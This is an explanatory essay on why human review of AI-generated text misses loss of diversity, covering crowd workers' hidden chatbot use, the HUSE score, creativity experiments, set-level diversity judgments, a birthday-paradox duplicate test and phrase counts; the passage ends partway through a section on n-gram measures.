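The simplest protection against anchoring is to have reviewers record their own label before they see the model's. The team keeps that label along with any later change. The first label remains independent, and the suggestion can still help the reviewer notice something they overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this order, so the case for it rests on the difference between their control group and the other groups. Labeling first takes longer than approving a draft without thinking, but their annotators were no faster with suggestions, though professional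 reviewers or people with simpler tasks might be.

A team that prefers to start from model drafts needs a control group that labels a random share of the documents without suggestions. With 200 documents in each group, a jump from 2% to 9.5%, like the one for "basing decisions on data", would be easy to notice. But for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, the team would need about 3,800 documents in each group if the groups labelled different ones. The team should also use only the control group's labels to test the model. Both the comparison and the test depend on people in the control group not consulting chatbots.

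To discourage reviewers from using AI, a team can ask them not to and make it less convenient. In the Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%. But people who were asked directly also included fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries, even when the researchers excluded summaries that looked machine-written. Xu and Malkin tried blocking copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking also removes one of the best signs of AI use, so they advise researchers to allow pasting and record it.

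Records of how people work are useful only if the team interprets them carefully. About 31% of participants in the drone survey copied or pasted something, so a single copy or paste is weak evidence of model use. Speed is also a poor guide, although Velutharambath and colleagues report that 64% of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. Suspected users in the drone survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers can also get around monitoring by photographing the screen and retyping the model's answer, and if the task is to choose a label, they have almost nothing to type. A team that records keystrokes should tell reviewers beforehand, as Xu and Malkin did.

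Paying reviewers by the hour instead of by the item would remove one reason to rush, but there is little evidence that it reduces AI use. The drone survey paid the equivalent of $15 an hour on both platforms, yet 8% of participants on one and 84% on the other were suspected of using AI, so the rate of pay cannot explain the difference. Both groups received a fixed fee per survey, so the experiment does not show what hourly pay would do. Hourly pay also wouldn't help people who use a chatbot because they don't understand the instructions or can't find the right words. Clearer guidelines and permission to answer in rough notes might help them more.

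## Why rating outputs one at a time hides narrowing

Even if raters work without AI suggestions and judge every answer accurately, their average rating can't show that a model has become repetitive. This follows from how averages are calculated, so more or better raters would not solve the problem.

### What an average rating depends on

Suppose a model gives the answer y to a request with probability p(y), and raters give that answer an average score of r(y). Over many answers, the model's average rating approaches

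Σ p(y) × r(y),

which means multiplying each possible answer's score by how often the model gives that answer, then adding up the results.

Suppose model A writes children's stories with ten plots, each equally often, and model B always uses the same one of those plots, about a lost pet. If every story scores 6 out of 7, both models average 6. Rating 10,000 stories instead of 100 won't reveal the difference between the models, and neither will the spread of the ratings, because every story gets the same score. Preference ratings won't reveal it either, since equally good stories from A and B will each win about half the time.

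Narrowing can even raise the average. If the lost-pet story scores 6.5 and the other nine score 6, model A averages 6.05 and model B averages 6.5. A team that keeps the model with the better ratings will keep B.

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes the extreme case of a model that only copies sentences from its training corpus. Its output would pass human review because people wrote those sentences, but the model could not write anything new.

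### When raters can notice repetition

The formula holds only if an answer gets the same score whatever else the rater has read. Raters who remember earlier answers may not score this way. Suppose a rater takes off one point whenever a story has the same plot as the one before. Model A repeats a plot one time in ten, so its average falls from 6 to 5.9, while Model B repeats its plot every time and falls to about 5. The average becomes 6 − Σ p(y)², where the sum is the chance that two random answers match, so a model with less variety now gets a lower rating.

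A rater can notice repetition only by seeing several answers to the same request. In many projects the queue mixes requests. If a model has one fixed answer to each of 500 requests, a rater who sees each request once will never see an answer repeated. Hashimoto and colleagues point out the same weakness in software that counts distinct phrases across requests. A team could instead show a rater several answers to one request side by side. Hashimoto and colleagues considered this for their own method but rejected it as expensive.

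Raters may also mark down whatever seems familiar from other reading. Someone who is tired of lost-pet stories will give them low scores, so a model that writes nothing else will see its average fall. Marking down familiar stories catches a model that has narrowed towards clichés, but misses one that always writes about a baker who loses his sense of smell, because each of those stories looks fresh to a new reader. It also penalises a model that writes clichés only as often as people do.

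### Adding the model's own probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues show that asking raters whether a person or a machine wrote each text also fails to detect narrowing. People know roughly what other people write, but not which sentences a model is unable to write.

Suppose human authors use the ten plots equally often, and a coin toss decides whether a judge sees a story by a person or by model B. People write lost-pet stories too, so a judge who doesn't know the model's habits has no reason to suspect a machine when shown one, and will do no better than guessing. A judge who knew how often the model uses each plot would say "machine" for every lost-pet story and "person" for the rest, and would be wrong only when a person had written about a lost pet, which happens in 1/2 × 1/10 = 5% of cases.

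More generally, the best guess is whichever source is more likely to have produced the text. It therefore depends on only two numbers: how probable the text is among human writers, and how probable it is for the model. Hashimoto and colleagues used this result to design a score called HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. They calculated it as follows:

1. They took 100 sentences by people and 100 by the model, written for the same tasks.
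2. Twenty crowd workers rated how typical each sentence was, and the team averaged their ratings. The average stands in for the sentence's probability among human writers, which nobody can measure directly.
3. The team calculated the logarithm of the model's probability for each sentence, including the human ones, and divided it by the sentence's length.
4. Each sentence now had two numbers, so it was a point on a graph. A simple classifier guessed who had written it by looking at the 16 nearest points and choosing the more common source.
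5. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses.

A score near 1 means the classifier could only guess, and a score of 0 means it was always right. In the example with ten plots, a judge who knew both probabilities exactly would give model B a score of 0.1 and a perfect model 1.

The second step depends on whether people can tell how common a sentence is. The team tested this on Reddit comments, because it could count how often each one occurred. The workers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the true frequency, so ratings seem to be a good substitute for counts, at least for short comments on a site the workers knew.

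The team also ran the classifier on the human ratings alone to get a quality score. The diversity score is 1 plus HUSE minus the quality score. If adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier much more accurate, the diversity score is low.

### What human ratings alone missed

The clearest results come from writing headlines for news stories, which the paper treats as summarisation, and replying to Reddit comments. The table below compares each model's results at temperatures of 1 and 0.7. At 1, the model picks each word with the probability it has learned. At 0.7, it picks likely words more often, so a word that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.7 times as likely.

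| Task | Temperature | Quality (ratings alone) | HUSE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature made individual headlines better, but the model almost stopped producing many of the headlines that people write. The human ratings reflected the improvement but not this narrowing. With those ratings alone, the classifier was wrong about 46% of the headlines, which is close to guessing. When it also had the model's probabilities, it was wrong about only 13%.

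One news story in the test was about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, firing Tom Donahoe, their president and general manager. The model's headline stated this plainly, while the human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Raters found both equally typical, with an average of 4.3 each, so the ratings did not reveal a problem. But the model was extremely unlikely to write the human version, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a president and general manager.

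Models run at a temperature of 1 scored at least 0.91 for diversity on all four tasks in the paper. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that human ratings are an adequate test for models used this way. That may not hold for current chatbots. The paper's models had learned only to imitate text, whereas developers have since trained chatbots on preference ratings, which could narrow their answers at any temperature.

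A developer also needs to know which outputs the raters saw. Of 26 papers on text generation at a leading 2018 conference, 14 reported both human ratings and an automatic measure of diversity. Hashimoto and colleagues say researchers almost always took the two measurements on different outputs. People rated carefully selected, high-probability text, while the diversity measure used ordinary random samples. A model could therefore appear both good and varied without being both at the same sampling setting.

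### What HUSE requires

HUSE requires many ratings for a routine check. Rating 200 sentences 20 times each takes 4,000 ratings for each model and setting. The team found that 50 examples were often enough, but they needed more than 20 raters per sentence when the model's text was hard to tell from human text. All the tests used single sentences, so it is unclear how well people can judge the typicality of a whole page.

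A low HUSE score is good evidence that a model's output differs from human writing, but a high score doesn't prove that they match, because a better classifier might still tell them apart. The diversity score is accurate only if raters notice every defect in quality. If they miss fluent false statements that the model's probabilities help to identify, the score will fall as though the output were less varied.

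The biggest obstacle for outsiders is that the method needs the model's probability for every sentence, including sentences that people wrote. A developer can calculate these probabilities for its own model, but a reviewer who sees only a chatbot's answers needs the company to provide them. The method is also harder to use on models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

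### Stories that improved one by one and became more alike

Experiments on writing show the same pattern without requiring access to a model's probabilities. The best known is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for ideas did so.

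Another 600 people then read six stories each, one at a time, and rated them on a nine-point scale without knowing that some writers had had help. Compared with stories by people who wrote alone:

- stories from the group with one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness, which here meant how suitable and publishable the story was;
- stories from the group with up to five ideas scored 8.1% and 9.0% higher.

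Readers also enjoyed the stories from both of these groups more. The writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured how alike the stories were by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and comparing it with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher in the group with one idea and 0.72 points higher in the group with up to five than in the group that wrote alone. These differences are statistically clear but not large, at about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone. Someone comparing two stories would probably not notice the increase.

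Stories could become more alike while readers found them more novel because each reader saw only six of the 293 stories, two on each topic. The novelty score averaged ratings for how novel, original and rare a story was, and a reader who sees six stories can't know how rare one of them is among 293. Most stories had about 12 ratings, so the averages were fairly reliable, but every reader lacked the same information.

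The stories by people who could ask for ideas were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that the writers had anchored on them. GPT-4 had produced all the ideas on a topic from the same short instruction, which the writers could not change. This may have made the stories more alike than if people had used a chatbot in their own way.

### Replications and a contrary result

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified replication in which the ideas came from a varied set of AI personas. Similarity was 0.49 points lower with one idea and 0.36 points lower with five, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 97 stories, the 95% confidence interval for one idea runs from about −1.5 to 0.5. That is too wide to conclude that personas make stories more varied, but an increase as large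 as the original study's 0.87 points looks unlikely. Narrowing seems to depend on how a team obtains its AI ideas.

Other experiments found bigger losses. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed a set of experiments in which each participant submitted one idea for outside evaluators to rate. According to Penn Today, the original analysis had found that people with ChatGPT produced more original and useful ideas than people without it. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, where two of the researchers work, reports that 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas for the toy shared overlapping concepts, while the ideas of people who worked without it were all unique.

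*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Ideas people produced with AI were less diverse than ideas people produced without it, by 0.86 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect. This difference is an average over different tasks and ways of using AI, so it doesn't contradict the result with varied personas.

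### Whether experts are harder to fool

The readers in these experiments were mostly ordinary people, and a team might hope that experts would do better. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) compared several kinds of judge in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write four stories each. Each story could be up to five sentences long and had to use a different set of three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Removing stories that were much too short or too long left 431.

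By automatic measures, the models wrote in a more complex style, but their stories were less novel, less surprising and less diverse than the human ones. The difference in diversity held for all four sets of words, and some of it is easy to see in a list of repeated phrases. No five-word phrase in the list for human stories occurred more than twice. In the models' stories, which numbered at most 240, "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times and "in the heart of a" another 20, though nobody would object to either phrase in a single story.

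The judges disagreed about which stories were more creative:

- 96 crowd workers, who rated 273 of the stories, preferred the models' stories;
- three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4), which rated all 431, did too;
- two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience, who also rated all 431, mostly agreed with the automatic measures.

The crowd workers and the language models tended to give higher ratings to stories with more complex language, including longer ones, while the two experts paid more attention to meaning.

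The language models were also the most consistent judges. Their ratings of the stories scored 0.86 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and 0.43 to 0.71 for the crowd workers. A team that chose its judges by how well they agreed would have chosen the language models, even though their verdict differed from the experts' and the automatic measures'.

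The experiment can't show that expertise protects against this mistake, because each expert read all 431 stories while each crowd worker read about 14. An expert may have marked down the thirtieth story set "in the heart of" something because the phrase had become tiresome, and a crowd worker who had read as many might have done the same. Two experts are also too few to represent experts in general. To separate the effects of expertise and exposure, a team could give some crowd workers all the stories and some experts only 14.

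The models' outputs may also be similar partly because all 60 ran at a temperature of 0.7, at which the headlines in Hashimoto and colleagues' study lost much of their variety. But the repetition appeared across different models, so it isn't specific to one of them.

### What a different rating form could reveal

The argument about averages applies to quality ratings. Reviewers can also describe each item, for example by writing down a story's plot. They still read one story at a time, but someone can later count how many stories are about lost pets.

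Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, used descriptive scores in a similar way. They took 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US electoral college and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one under three sets of instructions. GPT-5 then scored every essay on six structural features. The rewritten essays were better on average, but the variance in how their parts fitted together fell by 70% to 78%, so the standard deviation roughly halved. The rewritten essays varied more than the originals in how many perspectives they considered and, under more specific instructions, in the depth of their arguments.

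No human raters scored the essays, so we don't know whether people could do this consistently enough. A smaller spread can also be an improvement. If rewriting mainly helped students whose paragraphs had no clear order, the essays would become more alike in structure, which a teacher would welcome. Deciding whether the change matters requires knowing which essays changed and how.

### Where a human reviewer helps least

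Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested whether adding a person to an AI writing process restores some of the variety. Each story went through a chain of planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, and each contributor saw the previous stage's output. In some chains, six different people did the work, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did all of it.

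A separate group of 227 people rated the stories' creativity on a seven-point scale. Each rater read eight stories, all from different chains. The AI chains averaged 5.10 and the human chains 4.35. Li and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt. The AI chains scored lower on this measure, at 0.19 compared with 0.53 for the human chains. In two separate AI chains, the story was about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

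The team then gave people a single role in chains otherwise run by AI. The stories became more diverse and kept their high ratings when a person wrote the initial plan. They also became more diverse when people did the revising, but their ratings fell. Having people write the first draft or review the stories increased diversity much less. Reviewers pointed out a story's strengths and weaknesses and suggested how to make it more creative. They saw one story at a time, so they could improve it but couldn't know that another chain had the same plot. The AI that revised the story after them may also have limited their influence, since in the all-AI chains it mostly rephrased or elaborated on what was already there.

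While checking the human contributions for signs of AI use, Li and colleagues found that several people in different chains had written the same plot, about a dragon and a world without pain. Anyone reading one of these stories could have seen that it ignored the prompt, but the researchers could see the shared plot only by comparing chains. They suspected an outside source and removed the stories.

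## Whether people can judge the variety of a whole set

A team can make comparisons like the one that exposed the dragon plot part of ordinary review by showing one person several outputs for the same request and asking about them as a group. Experiments give some idea of how well people judge such groups, at least for small sets of short texts.

### What ten answers reveal

Suppose a model has ten plots and uses each of them equally often. A set of ten stories contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-ten chance of sharing a plot, so the set has 4.5 matching pairs on average. Now suppose that 60% of the stories are about a lost pet and the other nine plots share the remaining 40% equally. The chance that two random stories match is again the sum of the squared shares:

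0.6² + 9 × (0.4/9)² = 0.378.

The average number of matching pairs is then 45 × 0.378, or about 17.

A reader can notice this without counting pairs. If lost pets account for 60% of plots, at least five of the ten stories will have the same plot 83% of the time, compared with only 1.6% of the time if all plots are equally common. One set can still mislead, and several sets give a much more reliable answer, because the number of matching pairs typically varies around its average by about 2 in the even case and about 8 in the uneven one.

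Matches reveal little about rare content. A story type with a share of one in 1,000, like the hairless cat, adds one millionth to the sum of squares, so its disappearance has no visible effect. Even if the model loses one of its ten plots and uses the other nine equally, the average number of matches rises only from 4.5 to 5. Set review can therefore show that something has become too common, but it will rarely detect the loss of unusual content, which is how model collapse begins.

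### When two answers count as the same

The arithmetic assumes that a reader can tell whether two answers match. Two lost-pet stories may share no sentences, and two correct answers to a sum may be worded entirely differently. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2026) that the right test for a match depends on the request. They use the term functional diversity for differences a user would find meaningful, and they distinguish eight kinds of request.

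| Kind of request | Example | What may usefully differ | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | 99% |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer | 99% |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The number | 87% |
| Mathematical problem | Count the divisors of 196 | The method | Not tested |
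| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution | 92% |
| Encyclopedia question | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective | 85% |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Plot, genre, tone and so on | 74% |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The point of view | 92% |

The number 196 has nine divisors, so if a model is asked ten times how many there are, all ten answers should be nine. If it gave ten different numbers, at least nine would be wrong. The answers could still vary usefully if one listed the divisors and another worked them out from the prime factors. A story has no single correct plot, so variety is useful there, and a user who asks again gets nothing new if all ten stories are about a lost pet. When Jain and colleagues asked models for different answers without saying what should differ, the models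 gave an average of two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. A reviewer who rewarded variety in every task would encourage this mistake.

The team tested its categories on 22 people, who each judged 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as "same" or "different". Half were told only to mark differences that a user would find meaningful. The other half were also told what should count as a difference for each kind of request. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to apply much the same distinctions without being taught them.

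Annotators agreed on 90% of the pairs overall, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. They agreed least about creative writing, at 74%, when chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement. People therefore disagree most about what counts as a match in stories, where a reviewer most needs to recognise one.

The study probably makes the task look a little easier than it is. For two of the three methods of producing pairs, the team asked the model to vary the same features that the study's categories list, which may have made the differences obvious. Each category had only 15 pairs, and the team left out mathematics because the annotators weren't proficient enough to judge it. The annotators compared two answers at a time, so the study doesn't show whether they could judge ten together.

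### How well people rate a set

To test whether people can rate variety, researchers need sets whose variety is already known. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowd workers write them. Each worker first wrote five responses to the same text, making their content and structure as different as possible. The worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times. This produced one set with varied content and one that repeated a single message in different words.

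One of the texts was a question from someone who had missed the first 20 minutes of something. In the varied set, one answer was that the person had missed nearly everything, and another was to ask why they even cared. In the other set, all five answers amounted to "not much". Like the lost-pet stories, these five are all acceptable and differ only on the surface.

The experiment covered three tasks: writing endings for short stories, replying to Reddit comments, and continuing three-word openings from film dialogue. Each task had 200 sets of five responses. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the best possible cut-off between high and low scores put a set in the correct group. Guessing would be right half the time.

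| Task | Average human rating | Best sentence-similarity software | Counting distinct phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Replies to comments | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Three-word openings | 89% | 82% | 68% |

The rank correlations between the human ratings and the true group were 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78. With two groups of equal size and few tied scores, even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.87, so all three are stronger than they appear, and the ratings of the story endings were close to the maximum.

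People did worse than simple software in a second test, where a language model wrote the sets at different temperatures. For replies to comments, human ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.89 for the share of distinct phrases. Tevet and Berant take this as a sign that temperature mostly changes wording, not content. Another possible reason is that the model wrote more nonsense at high temperatures and raters marked those sets down for it.

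The pilot tests support that suspicion. Graduate students in language technology tended to give a varied set a low diversity rating if the responses were bad. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality. They also had each worker write a response, to make sure the worker had read the text. The paper gives no figures for the effect of quality or how well the remedy worked.

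This bias could hide a loss of variety. If a new model writes smoother stories than the old one but with fewer plots, people may rate the old model's stories as less diverse because the prose is clumsier. A team that uses such ratings to compare two models should check whether the sets also differ in quality.

The students in the pilot also found it hard to judge sets of more than ten responses. The number of pairs grows much faster than the set, from 45 in a set of ten to 190 in a set of 20. For replies to comments, rating the similarity of each pair separately cost about three times as much as rating whole sets of five and tracked temperature less closely, with a correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.81.

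Asking specifically about content made little difference either. When workers rated only the variety of wording, their scores still separated the two groups of replies 79% of the time, even though the wording was supposed to be equally varied in both. The workers may have been unable to ignore content, or the rephrased replies may also have been more alike in wording.

In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, however, Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) considered diversity too hard for annotators to estimate, citing the paper that introduced HUSE. They had people rate only quality and measured diversity by counting word sequences in 50,000 samples for each setting. Nobody could read that many samples, but such counts also did poorly at separating different messages from one message in different words. The two findings are compatible because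 people can judge meaning in a small set and software can cover a large one.

However, Tevet and Berant gave their workers an easy contrast between five different answers and five versions of one answer. Real narrowing is seldom that extreme, and most of the responses were a single sentence. The results also depend on averaging many ratings. The researchers found they needed at least 200 sets per task, with ten ratings each, for stable results. A single reviewer who glances at one set will be much less reliable.

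### Comparing three stories at a time

People judging longer texts need a simpler question. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) showed people a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and asked which candidate was closer to the reference. The instructions were to compare themes, the course of events and the outcome, and to ignore style, setting, names and length. A story about a shipwreck and one about a stranded spaceship could therefore count as similar.

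The human stories came from a Reddit forum where people write fiction for one another's prompts. Each story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two stories for a prompt were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, wrote the rest. One annotator in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 groups of three, and they agreed on 86% of the groups.

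| Reference story by | Candidates by | Groups | Which candidate people found closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model, a person | 7 | The same model, 100% |
| A model | Another model, a person | 28 | The other model, 91% |
| A model | The same model, another model | 18 | The same model, 89% |
| A person | Another person, a model | 11 | The model, 73% |

In the other 36 groups, neither candidate came from the model that wrote the reference, and annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time. One would expect this if all the models' stories were about equally close to the reference.

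The last row of the table is the most surprising, because a story by a person was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write an average kind of story. If the stories were points on a map, the human ones would be scattered in all directions and the models' would cluster around the middle. If one human story were a mile north of the middle and another a mile east, they would be about 1.4 miles apart, so each would be closer to a model's story at the middle than to the other human story.

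That row covers only 11 groups, and people chose the model's story in eight. Chance would produce eight or more about 11% of the time. A much larger automatic comparison of ten models and human writers points in the same direction, and the human candidate was closer to a human reference in 31% of its cases. GPT-5 reduced each story to its theme, events and outcome, and other software compared the summaries. The automatic choices matched the annotators' 82% of the time, almost as often as the annotators matched each other. The 91% in the second row is based on more human judgments and is harder to attribute to chance.

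The comparison can reveal narrowing only if it includes both human and model references. If two sets differed only in subject, a reference from either set would usually be closer to a candidate from its own set. The models' stories were closer to other models' stories, but the human stories also tended to be closer to the models' stories. A team could run this test on an old and a new data set, with some references from each. Annotators took an estimated four minutes per group, so 100 groups with two judgments each would take about 13 hours.

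These annotators judged only similarity, not how varied a whole collection was. The result is also specific to short stories by popular amateur authors. But it does show that people can notice similarities between stories even when they would have no reason to fault any of them individually.

In the same study, models also read all the earlier stories for a prompt and tried to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled the human ones. Jain and colleagues had more success when they told models which features to change. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues counted how many of a model's five answers differed from one another and did not compare them with human writing. A model's five stories can be distinct and still be more like other models' stories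 than like human ones.

### Estimating how many different outputs exist

A person can't compare every pair in a large sample. A reviewer who reads 200 stories in sets of ten sees only 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs together. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a way to use human judgment on only a few pairs. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that developers train against a second network that separates real pictures from generated ones.

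Their method relies on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%, because 23 people form 253 pairs. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of s images from the generator.
2. Have software pick out the most similar pairs, for example the top 20.
3. Have a person look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat this with new samples, to see how often a sample of size s contains a duplicate.

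If about half of the samples of s images contain a matching pair, the generator can produce roughly s² different images. Suppose it can produce N images, each equally often. A sample has about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the expected number of matches is s²/(2N). The chance of at least one match is then about 1 − e^(−s²/(2N)), which reaches 50% when N is 0.72 × s², so s² is accurate enough for a rough estimate.

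Two GANs trained on the 200,000 CelebA faces produced duplicates in at least half of the samples of about 400. The s² rule, which squares the sample size, gives at most 160,000 different faces for each GAN, fewer than the training set contained. For a third generator, duplicates were this frequent only in samples of 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces. A person had to look at only 20 of the 79,800 pairs in a sample of 400.

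The test also showed that one generator, trained on a collection of small pictures, produced far more variety for some subjects than for others. Duplicates appeared in samples of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars or frogs, which corresponds to about 250,000 different aeroplanes and 2,500 different cars. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture the researchers could find, so the generator was not simply copying. Someone who checked only for copied training data would have missed the limited variety.

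*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the s² rule assumes all outputs are equally likely. Suppose that a generator produces one picture 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A sample of 20 will contain that picture at least twice in 61% of cases, and the rule would then give an estimate of about 400 different pictures, although the generator can produce vastly more. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a fault in a generator. The test is best understood as estimating the effective number of outputs, which is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares. For the model that writes about lost pets 60% of the time, this number is 1/0.378, or 2.6, although the model has ten plots.

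If the software misses duplicates, a generator looks more varied than it is, because the person checks only the pairs on the shortlist. The person's judgment can also fail. Another type of generator produced faces so blurry that the researchers could not tell whether two were the same. Among pictures of bedrooms, the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 pictures.

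With text, the reviewer has to decide what counts as a duplicate before starting. Two stories will almost never match word for word, but they may well share a plot. A model with 100 equally likely plots would have a better than even chance of repeating one within 13 stories, and a model with 10,000 would have the same chance within about 120. To find these repeats, the software has to shortlist stories by plot, as Thennal D K and Hatzel did with their summaries, and the reviewer has to apply the same definition of a duplicate to every sample.

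### Whether people underestimate variety

People who judge variety without counting may underestimate it. *On the Misperception of Variability* (Kareev, Arnon and Horwitz-Zeliger, 2002) reports five experiments in which people perceived things as less variable than they were. None of the experiments used passages of text. The paper's explanation is that people judge a population by the spread in a small sample and don't correct for the sample's size. A small sample usually misses the extremes, so its spread around its own average tends to be too small. For a sample of five numbers, the variance measured this way averages 80% of the true value.

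*Estimating Variability Across Numeric and Spatial Information* (Spahr, 2020) describes similar findings from earlier research with random numbers and hurricane tracks, in which people estimated averages well but underestimated variability. *Good sampling, distorted views* notes that working memory limits how many items a person can consider at once, which may add to the problem.

If these results carry over to text, a reviewer would underestimate the variety of every set. A comparison between two sets could still be sound if they are the same size. With ten equally likely plots, five stories contain 4.1 different plots on average and 20 stories contain 8.8. A reviewer who remembers 20 old stories and reads five new ones could easily conclude that half of the plots have disappeared, even if the range of plots hasn't changed.

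Training may help. Bishop, Thompson and Parker, in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, had 100 people with a background in science or social science judge whether two samples of data points came from the same population. Participants improved with practice, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples before answering. The same training might help less with stories, which are much harder to take in at a glance than points on a graph.

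A picture of the whole set might also help, but people can misread it. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a writing tool that asks a model the same question 12 times and maps the answers, with a yellow zone where they cluster. Before hearing an explanation, only four of 16 participants understood that the zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A reviewer who made that mistake would choose more of the answers that were already too common in the set. Khan and Wester recommend labels that clearly separate "common" from "good".

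The same participants had first rated single outputs without knowing which system wrote them. Texts that the tool had steered away from the common answers scored 3.40 out of 5 for originality, compared with 2.85 for ordinary ones, but the differences between the four systems were not statistically significant. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that readers can't see originality in a single text. The misreading of the map is easier to interpret, because even in a small group, many people should have understood it well.

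### Noticing a slow loss

Narrowing is harder to notice when it happens gradually. Suppose that a team adds ten batches of stories to its collection, one after another, and that the share of lost-pet stories rises from 10% in the original set to 60% in the last batch, in steps of five percentage points. The other nine plots share the rest equally. In sets of ten, the average number of matching pairs changes as follows:

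| Share of lost-pet stories | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs in a set of ten | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 17.0 |

The average never rises by more than 2.4 pairs from one batch to the next. Chance typically moves the count in a single set by about 2 pairs in the first batches and by 7 or 8 in the last. A reviewer who compares each batch only with the one before may therefore approve all ten, even if they spot every pair of matching plots. The rise from 4.5 to 17 is much easier to see, but only if the team has kept stories from the original set and shows them next to the new ones.

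Reviewers who have worked through all the batches might still notice the repeated plot because they are tired of reading about lost pets, or they might come to see it as normal. The experiments above can't settle this, because none asked working data reviewers to judge successive data sets. The participants were mostly crowd workers or volunteers who knew they were judging similarity or variety, whereas a reviewer with a queue of documents is usually looking for something else.

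A team can test its own reviewers by adapting Tevet and Berant's design. It would prepare sets in which lost-pet stories make up 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, match them for quality, and mix them into the ordinary work without telling reviewers which is which. Only some reviewers would have an original set for comparison. The share of lost-pet stories at which most reviewers in each group raise the problem would show how much narrowing that group can be expected to catch, and the difference between the groups would show how much the original set helps.

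## Counting and searching across the whole data set

A reviewer who compares sets of ten stories can see that one plot has become too common, but can't tell whether a rare kind of story has vanished from a collection of millions. Software can search the whole collection, but someone has to decide what it counts. Each of the usual measures of variety can also stay level or improve while the collection becomes less varied.

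### Counting phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n words. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) defines distinct-n as

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

"The dog ran home" and "the dog ran away" contain six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. A lower score means more repetition.

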